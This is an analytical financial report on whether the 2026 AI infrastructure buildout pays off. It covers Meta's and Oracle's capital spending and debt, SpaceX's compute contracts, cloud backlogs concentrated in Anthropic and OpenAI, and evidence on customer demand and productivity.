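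Better AI is a plausible cause. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* attributed most of a 10% rise in ad prices in late 2025 to improved ad performance. But a strong economy or a rival's troubles would also raise prices, and Meta doesn't separate these effects. In October it credited AI with helping engagement and ad sales but did not say how much of the growth came from AI, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

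Meta's higher spending has not produced faster revenue growth. Revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2025 and 26% again a year later, while quarterly capital spending rose 80%. Sustaining that growth rate does require adding more revenue each year, though. Meta added $13.4 billion to its quarterly revenue in the latest year, compared with about $10.6 billion the year before.

When applied to Meta, the test used for the other companies depends heavily on how much advertising revenue would have grown without the new spending. Meta's capital spending in the first half of 2026 ran at about $102 billion a year, which at 31 cents per dollar would require $32 billion of additional yearly revenue. Advertising revenue grew by $52 billion at a yearly rate, so Meta passes only if it would have grown by no more than about 10% without the new spending. The cloud companies face less of this uncertainty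 because they could hardly have rented out so much more compute without building it.

### What experiments can and cannot settle

Meta could measure the effect of a new ad-ranking system directly. It would randomly split users into two groups, show one group ads chosen by the new system and the other ads chosen by the old one, and compare what the two groups bought. Because the split is random, an economic boom would affect both groups equally.

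The figures Meta gave in October come from a comparison of businesses instead. Advertisers who used recommendations from its AI business assistant got nearly 5% more conversions (sales or other actions an advertiser wants) at the same cost per conversion. They also spent 9% more on ads than similar businesses that did not use the recommendations. If businesses chose whether to use the assistant, some of the difference may have other causes, because a growing company is more likely both to try new tools and to increase its advertising.

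The two figures are also inconsistent if they describe the same businesses over the same period. A business that gets 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion spends 5% more, not 9%. Meta probably measured the figures over different groups or periods, which makes it harder to estimate how much extra revenue the assistant brought in.

Even a perfect experiment on ad ranking would not test the returns on Meta's most ambitious spending, which is on its Muse models. A ranking system predicts whether a person will click on an ad or buy something. Muse models are general-purpose and compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ranking could keep improving even if Muse failed. Meta publishes only the total of its capital budget, so shareholders can't compare the gains from ranking with the cost of ranking alone.

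Meta reported that its Muse models reduced the cost of processing content in offline evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Offline tests use stored data instead of the live service, so they can show a lower cost but not whether people would use the apps more or buy more from advertisers.

Meta's research and development expenses grew by $14.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than half as much as its revenue grew. Not all of that was for AI, since Meta also develops headsets and smart glasses.

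### The plan to sell surplus compute

On July 1, the day after many technology shares ended their worst month of 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was planning a cloud business. Griffin and Wagner's *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI compute* described a service that would sell outside customers access to computing power and AI models. Reuters' *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI capacity, Bloomberg News reports* said the plan was still in development and could change. By July 9, Mark Zuckerberg had confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea, which he said "makes sense" (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*).

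Meta's shares closed 8.8% higher on July 1, recovering about 70% of what they had lost in June. CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds that would face Meta as a new competitor, fell 13.9% and 17%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026).

Investors evidently saw a new source of income, but the direct income could be modest. If Meta rented out a fifth of the capacity it buys with a $140 billion budget, it would need about $8.7 billion a year in rent, or 31 cents per dollar spent, to cover the cost and earn a 10% return. That is only about 3% of Meta's current annual revenue. The plan was probably worth more to shareholders as insurance, because data centers that Meta could not use profitably might still earn rent.

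Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) described the same news as a sign of overbuilding and argued that people were not using Meta's own models enough to fill its data centers. In October 2025, Zuckerberg had already dismissed worries about overbuilding, although Meta had no cloud business to absorb a surplus, according to Briefly's *Meta's higher spending in pursuit of AI payoff shakes investors*.

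A simple surplus of compute doesn't explain Meta's other decisions. In January, Meta (2026) listed payments for other companies' cloud services among the main causes of its rising costs, so it expected to be short of compute. Li described a shortage in April, and Zuckerberg did so again in late July. Meta also raised the bottom of its budget range in July and October, whereas a company with too many data centers would normally slow its spending.

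Both readings could be right at different times. New data centers open in large blocks, and Meta's products may take months to fill them. Renting out the spare capacity in the meantime would be sensible and would be weak evidence about long-term demand. Multi-year contracts would be stronger evidence of overbuilding, because Meta would be giving up compute that it had said it needed for its own products.

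Renting out spare computing capacity would also bring in less when Meta most needed the income. If demand for AI disappointed, other companies would have spare capacity too, and rents would fall. Meta would then have to compete with AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, which already have cloud customers.

By the end of September the plan had brought in little, if any, revenue. Meta's total non-advertising revenue, including headsets and glasses, was $1.5 billion in the third quarter, only about $0.1 billion more than in the second.

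### July and October: less cash and more lawsuits

In July Meta (2026) reported that second-quarter capital spending used nearly all of its operating cash flow. Free cash flow was $784 million, down 91% from a year earlier. The shares fell 4.2% after hours to $560.85, according to Fortune (2026). Management gave no spending forecast for 2027 but planned to build capacity as fast as possible over the next two years, according to Dolphin Research's *META (Minutes)* (2026).

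Operating income from Meta's apps fell 6% to $23.4 billion, although their revenue grew 28%. If the whole $2.4 billion legal charge belonged to the apps, their operating income would have risen about 3% without it. Even then, other costs would have absorbed nearly all of the added revenue.

Meta had plenty of money, with $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June after raising $24.9 billion by selling bonds in the second quarter. But shareholders no longer got the buybacks they were used to. Meta spent $22.9 billion on buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026.

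The October results were better than the 37% fall in operating income suggests. Revenue of $64.6 billion beat forecasts, and the fall came entirely from a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over the effects of social media on teenagers. According to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), operating income would have been $22.9 billion without that charge. That is 11% more than the $20.5 billion Meta (2026) reported for the same quarter of 2025.

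An 11% rise is still a weak return on this much investment. Annualized, it amounts to $9.4 billion, or about 9% of Meta's capital spending in the first half, compared with 23% at Google Cloud and 15% at AWS. The comparison disadvantages Meta because its profit reflects the full cost of developing Muse and of its headset business, while the Google and Amazon figures cover only their cloud divisions.

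Just before Meta's results, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion over an older privacy scandal, about three-quarters of the cash its business brings in each quarter. Meta plans to appeal. The shares rose after hours on October 21, by as much as 7% according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Management then said that investment would stay high after 2026, and Li warned of further legal losses. The shares were down 5.4% during the next day's trading.

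Meta now plans to create a class of non-voting stock, which would let it raise cash without weakening Zuckerberg's control. As with Alphabet's share sale, existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

Meta may need outside money soon. It had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, and its current forecast for the year is $135 billion to $145 billion. To reach even the bottom of that range, it would have to spend $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third. Meta forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion. Even if all the revenue it added over the third quarter became cash, it would have a cash deficit of $5 billion to $18 billion for the quarter.

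### What Muse earns

In September, Meta launched its Muse personal agent, which carries out tasks for a user. In October, it opened Muse Wonder, its first model meant to match the leading ones, to the public. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up an agent in the first six weeks. Zuckerberg estimated that about a quarter of them used it on a typical day, most often for shopping, with an average purchase above $200.

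Meta named subscriptions and fees on purchases as possible sources of income but gave no revenue figure for Muse. If all 10 million people paid $20 a month and each bought $200 of goods a month through Muse, with a 5% fee on those purchases, Meta would earn $3.6 billion a year. Those assumptions are generous, but at 31 cents per dollar, that income would justify only about $12 billion of capital spending, less than a tenth of the 2026 budget.

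Meta can reach many more people than that, since 3.6 billion used at least one of its apps each day in June. But serving more users takes more compute, so profit depends on the tenfold gain in efficiency that Meta expects within a year. Zuckerberg hopes to make Muse highly profitable within several years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). Until then, advertising has to pay for Muse and the data centers it runs on.

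## Oracle and SpaceX: AI data centers built with borrowed money

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta still pay for most of their data centers with cash from their existing businesses. Oracle and SpaceX rely much more on outside money, so the opinion of lenders matters to them as much as that of shareholders. Oracle's spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $23.7 billion in the year to May, and SpaceX announced its first bond sale within a week of its stock market listing.

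### How debt changes the risk

Suppose two companies each build a $10 billion data center. The first pays cash, while the second puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion at 8%. If both open a year late, both lose a year of income, but the second must also pay $640 million in interest. If it doesn't have the money, it has to borrow more or sell shares when investors already know about the delay.

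Debt also magnifies gains and losses. If the finished data center is worth only $8 billion, the first company loses a fifth of its investment and the second loses its entire $2 billion. If it is worth $12 billion, the second company doubles its money.

Repayment dates add another risk. A company that borrows for five years to build something that needs ten years to pay for itself must refinance halfway through. Longer bonds avoid that problem but can outlast the equipment. Oracle's newest bonds run until 2046. If its servers last five years, it will have replaced them about three times by then.

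### Oracle's spending and its orders

Oracle sells databases and business software and rents out computing power. Its fiscal year ends in May, and it published its annual results on June 10, between the two waves of selling (Oracle, 2026). It reported the following quarter in September (Oracle, 2026).

| | Year to May 2025 | Year to May 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $20.8 billion | $32.0 billion | $23 billion |
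| Capital spending | $21.2 billion | $55.7 billion | about $28 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$0.4 billion | −$23.7 billion | −$5 billion |
| Borrowings at the end | $92.6 billion | $129.5 billion | $125.3 billion |
| Backlog at the end | about $138 billion | $638 billion | $664 billion |

The August borrowings come from 凤凰网's *甲骨文为AI扩张筹资200亿美元，股价却跌近9%* (2026). None of these totals includes the $26.6 billion that Oracle owed on operating leases in May.

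Oracle's interest expense was $4.6 billion in the year to May, or 22% of its operating income. At a 5% rate, annual interest on the bonds Amazon sold in March would be less than 3% of Amazon's operating income.

Oracle's revenue from cloud infrastructure, its business of renting out computing power, rose 93% in the quarter to May. But Oracle announced that it would raise about $40 billion in the new fiscal year, half of it by gradually selling shares. According to Parameter, management planned about $70 billion of capital spending that year, plus $20 billion to $25 billion that customers would prepay. Oracle's shares fell about 35% in June, twice as much as Microsoft's. The most likely reason for the difference is Oracle's need for outside money.

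Some customers now pay Oracle for the chips in advance or supply their own. In June these arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware. They reduce Oracle's borrowing and leave the customer with much of the loss if the chips go unused. Prepayments also make cash flow look stronger than it is, because Oracle still has to provide the service. About $4.6 billion of the year's operating cash flow came from prepayments, and without them the deficit would have been $28.3 billion.

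Demand for Oracle's existing data centers looks solid. Customers were using 97.9% of its GPUs in the summer quarter, and Oracle renewed or resold GPU capacity at prices 20% higher, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% to $7.4 billion, an annualized increase of about $16 billion. At 31 cents of revenue per dollar spent, Oracle's $55.7 billion of capital spending would need to bring in $17 billion. Oracle is therefore about as close to passing this test as Microsoft, though Microsoft can pay for its data centers itself.

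In July the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above "junk", the grades that many pension funds and insurers avoid or may hold only in small amounts. For the new fiscal year, S&P raised its forecast of capital spending from $60 billion to between $90 billion and $95 billion, and of the cash shortfall from $24 billion to $42 billion, according to 钛媒体's *标普下调甲骨文评级至BBB-，距离垃圾级仅一步之遥*. The new spending forecast matches management's $70 billion plus the prepayments. Bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026).

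Oracle's shares peaked in September 2025 at a closing price of about $328, after the company reported a backlog of $455 billion. By November 2, 2026, the backlog had grown 46% and the shares had fallen 64%, to $119.22. Investors evidently would no longer pay for orders that Oracle had to borrow to fill. They also had reason to doubt the orders, since Bank of America estimated that one contract with OpenAI made up more than half of the backlog in June.

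### The October promise and the November sale

On October 28 Oracle tried to reassure investors by forecasting that capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion the year after. Analysts had generally expected free cash flow to still be negative that year, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion in new money through fiscal 2030, excluding refinancing of old debt. Its shares rose as much as 14% during the day, Dina (2026) reported in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*, and closed up 10.7%.

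Five days later Oracle set out to raise the whole $20 billion at once, half in shares and half in bonds. Its stock fell 8.8% on November 2. In *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*, Ehsan (2026) measured a 17.5% loss from the October 28 close, about half of it before the announcement.

Finance chief Hilary Maxson had described the $20 billion as the rest of the funding already planned for the fiscal year. Oracle had announced $40 billion in June and had since raised half of it. But the timing was new, because in June Oracle had not expected to issue more debt in 2026. Its fundraising for the calendar year had also reached at least $65 billion, more than the $45 billion to $50 billion that Oracle (2026) had planned in February.

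Oracle sold 86.2 million new shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the last closing price before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). To raise the same amount, it would have needed to sell only 69 million shares at the October 28 price, or about 30 million at the 2025 peak. Increasing the share count by 2.85% at that discount costs existing shareholders only about 0.3% of the value of their holdings. The share price fell much more than that, probably because investors worried about why Oracle was in such a hurry.

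Bond investors also asked for a higher spread than in February, when Oracle sold $25 billion of notes. The spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on government bonds of similar length.

| Notes due | Amount | Interest rate | Spread in November | Spread on the closest February notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.0 billion | 7.00% | 2.40 points | 0.95 points |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.45% | 2.75 points | 1.15 points |
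| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.85% | 3.05 points | 1.30 points |
| 2037 | $2.5 billion | 8.00% | 3.10 points | 1.45 points |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 8.65% | 3.35 points | 1.70 points |

The rate on the longest notes was 2.1 percentage points higher than in February. Nearly four-fifths of that increase, 1.65 points, came from the wider spread, which reflects lenders' view of Oracle and AI debt. The rest came from higher government bond yields.

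Oracle can afford these notes. At an average rate of about 7.8%, they cost $777 million a year in interest. That is about $160 million more than at February's spreads, a difference of less than 1% of operating income. But if Oracle had to pay 7.8% on all $125.3 billion of its debt, its interest would rise to about $9.7 billion a year, from an annual rate of $5.8 billion in the spring quarter. This could happen only over many years, as old bonds mature and Oracle refinances them.

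Oracle is also unlikely to run out of money soon. It started the fiscal year with $31.9 billion in cash and securities and has now arranged the $40 billion it planned to raise. If it refinanced debts as they fell due, it would have about $24 billion left in May 2027, after covering the $42 billion shortfall that S&P forecasts and paying about $6 billion in dividends. The rating agency Fitch doesn't expect Oracle to need much more funding. But Oracle forecasts another six months of deficits after May 2027, and long delays at a few large sites could use up the remaining cash, forcing it to break its promise or cut its plans.

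### SpaceX's bonds and its two large tenants

SpaceX entered the AI business in February 2026 by taking over xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, and its Colossus data centers. It has been expanding a second campus, Colossus II, and in January it applied for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centers in orbit. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

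SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12 and rose steeply. The following Thursday the company announced its first bond sale, according to Semafor. It launched the sale on June 22, and the shares fell 16% that day, their third loss in a row. Borrowing so soon after a share offering suggested that SpaceX's plans would cost more than the offering had raised. But some of the loss was probably profit-taking after the rally, and Alphabet and Amazon were falling too.

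BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) quotes David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors as saying that the market that day was separating companies "receiving the checks" for AI construction from those writing them. SpaceX does both, since it buys chips for its own models and had already signed two of the industry's largest rental contracts.

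Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026, according to a securities filing described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Google agreed to pay $920 million a month through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with the full rate starting in October 2026, according to SpaceX's listing documents, as reported in *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026). At full rates, the two contracts bring in about $26 billion a year, eight times the revenue of SpaceX's AI division at the start of 2026.

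Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. It relies on an early draft of the listing documents, which put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt of power, about a quarter of the industry norm. That is too low to include the chips. At a hypothetical $40,000 each, the 110,000 GPUs Google rents would cost $4.4 billion, or nearly five months of Google's rent. Electricity, buildings and staff would add to that, though few investments pay for themselves so quickly.

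The full value of the contracts isn't guaranteed. Either side can end the Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice, so at any time SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion of the nearly $45 billion. While compute is scarce, SpaceX could probably find another tenant. But as with Meta's spare compute, tenants would be hardest to find if demand for AI weakened, and SpaceX would still have to repay its bonds.

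SpaceX has since borrowed much more. In the autumn Musk said it had closed $40 billion of debt financing. At a hypothetical 8% rate, interest would be $3.2 billion a year. The two contracts would bring in about eight times that before running costs, and Google's alone would bring in more than three times.

### How scarce money had become by November

Lenders had become more cautious over the summer. In August, *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (Stan, 2026) reported that Saudi banks could not fund all their planned projects and that Nvidia had brought in the investment firms Apollo, BlackRock and KKR for a $500 billion financing effort. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that worldwide sales of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. A few large deals can swing monthly totals, but the newsletter also quoted a data center executive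 who told the Financial Times that financing had become much harder. By mid-October, lenders were increasingly fearful and exasperated, according to *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026).

On November 2 Fortune published *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026), which described a shortage of capital. A large European bank was near its limit on lending to technology, media and telecom companies. Banks limit their lending to any one industry so that a single downturn can't ruin them, and a bank at its limit has to turn away even good borrowers. Companies must then attract other lenders, usually by paying more.

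Lenders also began asking for wider spreads and tougher cash-flow tests, even where a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). A cash-flow test requires a project's expected income to exceed its debt payments by a set margin. A data center expected to earn $1.5 billion a year after running costs can support $1.2 billion in annual debt payments if lenders require income of 1.25 times the payments, but only $1 billion if they require 1.5 times. Under the stricter test, the developer has to put in more of its own money.

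The largest companies could still raise money. Microsoft borrowed $25 billion. Meta planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares, although S&P had lowered the outlook for its credit rating to negative. Meta said in a filing that it wanted to act "before even more companies have absorbed available capital". Raising money early makes sense for one company, but when several do it, the shortage they fear comes sooner. Bank of America's analysts thought capital was still ample for companies with good credit ratings and for projects backed by suppliers. But a chipmaker that guarantees its customers' debts can lose both the sale and the money it guaranteed if they fail.

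Weaker borrowers had more trouble. Some neoclouds shelved bond sales, and OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors had committed about $11 billion. The Financial Times reported project delays, public opposition and shaky investor confidence, according to Parekh. But neither Ma nor The Culled Criterion identified a data center that a company had canceled for lack of money. Oracle did invoke force majeure, which excuses a company from obligations it can't meet for reasons beyond its control, on one project in September. A Reuters source blamed a delay in getting electricity, according to a report listed alongside BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle taps investors for US$20B to finance AI expansion* (2026).

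## Whether customers will pay enough

A hyperscaler that rents compute to an AI lab still depends on the lab's customers, because the lab can pay its bills only from sales to businesses and consumers or from investors' money, and investors will eventually want a return. CBS News raised this worry in its headline "Big Tech is all in on AI. Now all they need is customers" during the second wave of selling in June.

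### How much of the backlog two labs owe

In May, The Information reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years, which was more than 40% of Google's cloud backlog. Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for about half of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to a summary by the AI news site The Decoder. An anonymous post on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, broke down the total by company and gave the same figure for Google as The Information.

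Investors can now check these shares more closely because Anthropic had to disclose its contracts before its November IPO. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum Anthropic owes each large cloud company. For OpenAI, the best figures come from its suppliers and from trackers such as AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

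| Seller | Latest backlog | Signed by OpenAI | Anthropic's minimum | Labs' share now | Share in the Binance post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $578 billion | $138 billion | $110 billion | 43% | 51% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $250 billion | $44.9 billion | 44% | 49% |
| Oracle | $664 billion | about $300 billion | – | 45% | 54% |
| Alphabet | $568 billion | – | $121.3 billion | 21% | 43% |

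The current shares are approximate because they count contracts at full value, although OpenAI has already used some of the capacity, and leave out anything Anthropic orders beyond its minimums. Alphabet's share is the least certain because Anthropic's table of obligations omits another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing that the company expects to buy on Google's TPUs between 2028 and 2031. If Alphabet's backlog includes those purchases, the share is 43% to 48%.

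If Anthropic spends less than the minimums it promised Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can end the contracts only in limited cases, such as a serious breach that the supplier doesn't fix. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no publicly known cancellation terms, according to AIStockWire, so outsiders can't tell how much of the promised money OpenAI could avoid paying.

The German site dasTECHNO reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. The site uses AI to help produce its articles, so the figure needs confirmation, but it is consistent with Hood's July account of Microsoft's cloud customers.

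### When the seller owns part of the customer

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia own part of Anthropic. Alphabet may invest up to $40 billion in the company, according to a Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard. Critics call this circular funding because a supplier's investment can return to the supplier as payment for compute.

Suppose a hyperscaler buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on the hyperscaler's compute. The hyperscaler gets its $10 billion back, minus the cost of running the machines. It also reports $10 billion of revenue and owns a stake in the lab, although no outside customer has paid anything. Its free cash flow also looks better, because buying shares doesn't count as capital spending, while the lab's payment counts as operating cash flow.

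When a hyperscaler owns shares in an AI lab that is also its customer, it may report an investment gain if the lab's value rises, as Amazon did on its stake in Anthropic. If the lab fails, the hyperscaler loses a customer, part of its backlog and the value of its stake in the lab at the same time. PitchBook, a private investment data company, raised this concern about Amazon and Google, which it called Anthropic's largest investors and largest business partners.

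Loan guarantees can spread the risk further. The venture investor Tunguz wrote in July that Nvidia was guaranteeing leases on OpenAI's data centers and financing OpenAI's chip purchases, so the same borrowed dollar could appear in more than one company's backlog. Adding those backlogs together would overstate how much customers had promised to pay.

Circular funding explains only a small part of Anthropic's payments in 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. In the first half, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Even if Alphabet invests the full $40 billion, that would cover a third of what Anthropic must pay Google by 2033.

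Owning shares also gives these partners little say in where Anthropic buys its compute. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the main holders of one class of its shares as "strategic business partners," and those shares generally have no voting rights.

### What the labs earn and what they have promised

In June, Anthropic's accounts were still confidential, and investors relied on company statements and press reports. The figures in the table's first column come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, from Anthropic's May funding announcement, which its investor GIC (2026) published, and from newsletters by Augment and InterCapital.

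| Anthropic | As known in June | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $4.8 billion (first quarter) | $17.0 billion (third quarter) |
| Annualized revenue | over $47 billion (May) | about $80 billion (October, estimate) |
| Operating result | first profit expected in the second quarter | $567 million loss in the third quarter |
| Compute commitments | about $145 billion in three announced deals | $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure |
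| Latest fundraising | $65 billion (May) | $81.3 billion (November) |

The October estimate comes from the research company Sacra. CBS News reported the November fundraising figure in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Part of the rise in commitments reflects better disclosure, since the June total covered only three deals.

Sales have been higher than investors had reason to expect in June. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter, compared with its forecast of $10.9 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from 950 a year earlier.

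Anthropic's headline losses don't show how well its business is doing. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. When the company's value rises, accountants record a larger liability for the notes, but no cash leaves the company. The operating result, which excludes that effect, went from a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter to a profit of $974 million in the second, then back to a loss in the third. Without a $2.0 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations, the third quarter would have shown an operating profit.

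The cost of compute is a more serious concern. Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, but $1.72 in the third. Between the two quarters, its revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue went to compute. Anthropic blamed the drop on $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. If that is the main reason, the ratio should improve as cheaper long-term capacity becomes available.

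Prices were also falling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that cheaper new models and contractual discounts had reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next. Without those reductions, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. Growth had been 144% in the previous quarter, so price cuts explain very little of the slowdown.

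#### Are the contracts sound?

One defense of the contracts behind the concentrated backlogs is that they are sound if the labs' own sales keep growing. This is a better defense than the one from the trade commentator Cloud Wars, which answered worries about concentration by writing that "legendary companies are not judged by their risk-management capabilities." Readers can use Anthropic's accounts to estimate how much sales growth the contracts require.

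Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months from October 2026, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Anthropic now spends 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. To keep to that ratio, it would need about $120 billion of revenue in that period, which would require sales to grow about 24% a quarter, half the latest rate. This estimate somewhat overstates the revenue needed, because some of the $69.8 billion buys equipment that will last for years.

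Anthropic can afford that year's spending even if growth disappoints. It had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale added $81.3 billion. Its ability to pay in later years is less certain. It expects to incur nearly half of the $895.4 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $100 billion a year, or about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has some flexibility because about $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions that suppliers have not yet met or comes with a right to cancel.

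Customers have far more flexibility because they can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A few may matter a great deal, since about 250 each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year.

Less is known about OpenAI, which has not published accounts. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. The Anthropic figure is lower than the one in its filing because AIStockWire doesn't count every commitment. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. The figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating came from investors, who had adjusted OpenAI's number upward because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners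 as revenue and OpenAI doesn't.

OpenAI has promised its suppliers almost 15 years of current revenue if its annual revenue is $50 billion, or about ten years if it is $70 billion. The second ratio is roughly the same as Anthropic's. The $50 billion figure is the better measure of what OpenAI can afford, because OpenAI can't use a cloud partner's share of a sale to pay for compute. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's revenue slightly overstates what it has available.

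When the Financial Times published its report on October 8, Oracle's shares fell about 6% and those of the neocloud CoreWeave fell about 8%. Neither company had announced anything about OpenAI that day. Investors evidently used OpenAI's sales to judge how much its suppliers would be paid.

### Budgets under strain in June

By June, companies that used AI heavily had started to worry about the cost. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 204 American executives in May, and only 26% said they could fully see AI's operating costs, Axios reported. Rahsaan Shears, who leads KPMG's AI work with businesses, said clients were spending their budgets faster than expected.

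Uber reportedly used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. At that pace it would have spent three times the budget by the end of the year. It then limited how much each employee could spend.

Neither example shows that AI wasn't worth the money. The KPMG survey measured executives' knowledge of costs, and an executive who can't see the full bill may still be getting good value. Uber's programmers clearly wanted the tools, but the spending limit shows that managers would not pay for everything employees would use. Usage before the limit was therefore a poor guide to how much Uber would pay in the long run.

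A company can use AI heavily and run up a large bill without getting much value from it. The bill is the amount of work the company gives to AI multiplied by the price, while the value is the extra income or savings that work produces. If a company's use triples while the price halves, its bill rises 50%, but it gains nothing if the additional work is a set of reports that nobody reads. Another company could spend much less on automating its invoicing and recover the cost within a month. Both companies help fill data centers, but the first is likely to cut its spending when it reviews the results.

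Companies also began asking whether they needed the most expensive models. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that some needed "a reliable workhorse — not a supercar." The cost of compute was falling in June, except for the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lower costs helped buyers but raised doubts about how long the two labs could charge so much more than their competitors.

#### Demand at what price?

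Mandeep Singh's estimate that demand for AI compute was at least five times supply does not necessarily contradict these signs of strain, because the amount people want depends on the price and on who pays it. An Uber programmer whose employer covers the whole bill will use far more AI than one with a monthly limit. Axios gave no method for the estimate, so it is unclear whether Singh meant demand at current prices or everything customers would like to run.

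Later evidence supports the view that compute was scarce, but it does not support the factor of five. Anthropic paid more for short-term compute in the third quarter than for long-term contracts, as buyers would expect during a shortage. Oracle also raised prices by 20% when it renewed or resold GPU capacity.

Customers kept spending after June. Millward reported that the number of Copilot customers using Microsoft's usage-based billing grew more than 75% in the third quarter, and that use of billing credits for AI agents on GitHub more than doubled. This billing ties spending to how much work the agents do, which is a better measure of value than the number of employees with access. Satya Nadella argued that it ties spending directly to the value agents deliver, but customers still have to find out whether the work was worth its price.

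### Does more AI use mean more output?

Programming is the best place to look for an answer, because programmers use AI heavily and much of their output can be counted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers whose employer had told them to double their output with AI. Each developer submitted twice as many code changes, and the share that the company later had to undo did not rise. This is good evidence that AI produced more usable code, but it doesn't show whether the company sold more software.

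Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not keep up, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A team with both increases would do more than twice as much coding per release as before.

Some of that extra code may be useful, for example by making existing software more reliable. New tools can also take years to change how a company works. But a business usually can't charge its customers for extra code. If review, testing or a lack of buyers limits what it sells, its income will grow more slowly than its AI use, and so will the amount it can reasonably spend on AI.

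### How much AI earns depends on what counts

AI infrastructure earns far more than the roughly $25 billion a year that some have claimed. AWS's AI business alone had reached that annual rate by July 2026, and Microsoft's was already larger. A better total for the industry is hard to give because companies define AI revenue differently and some of them count the same money.

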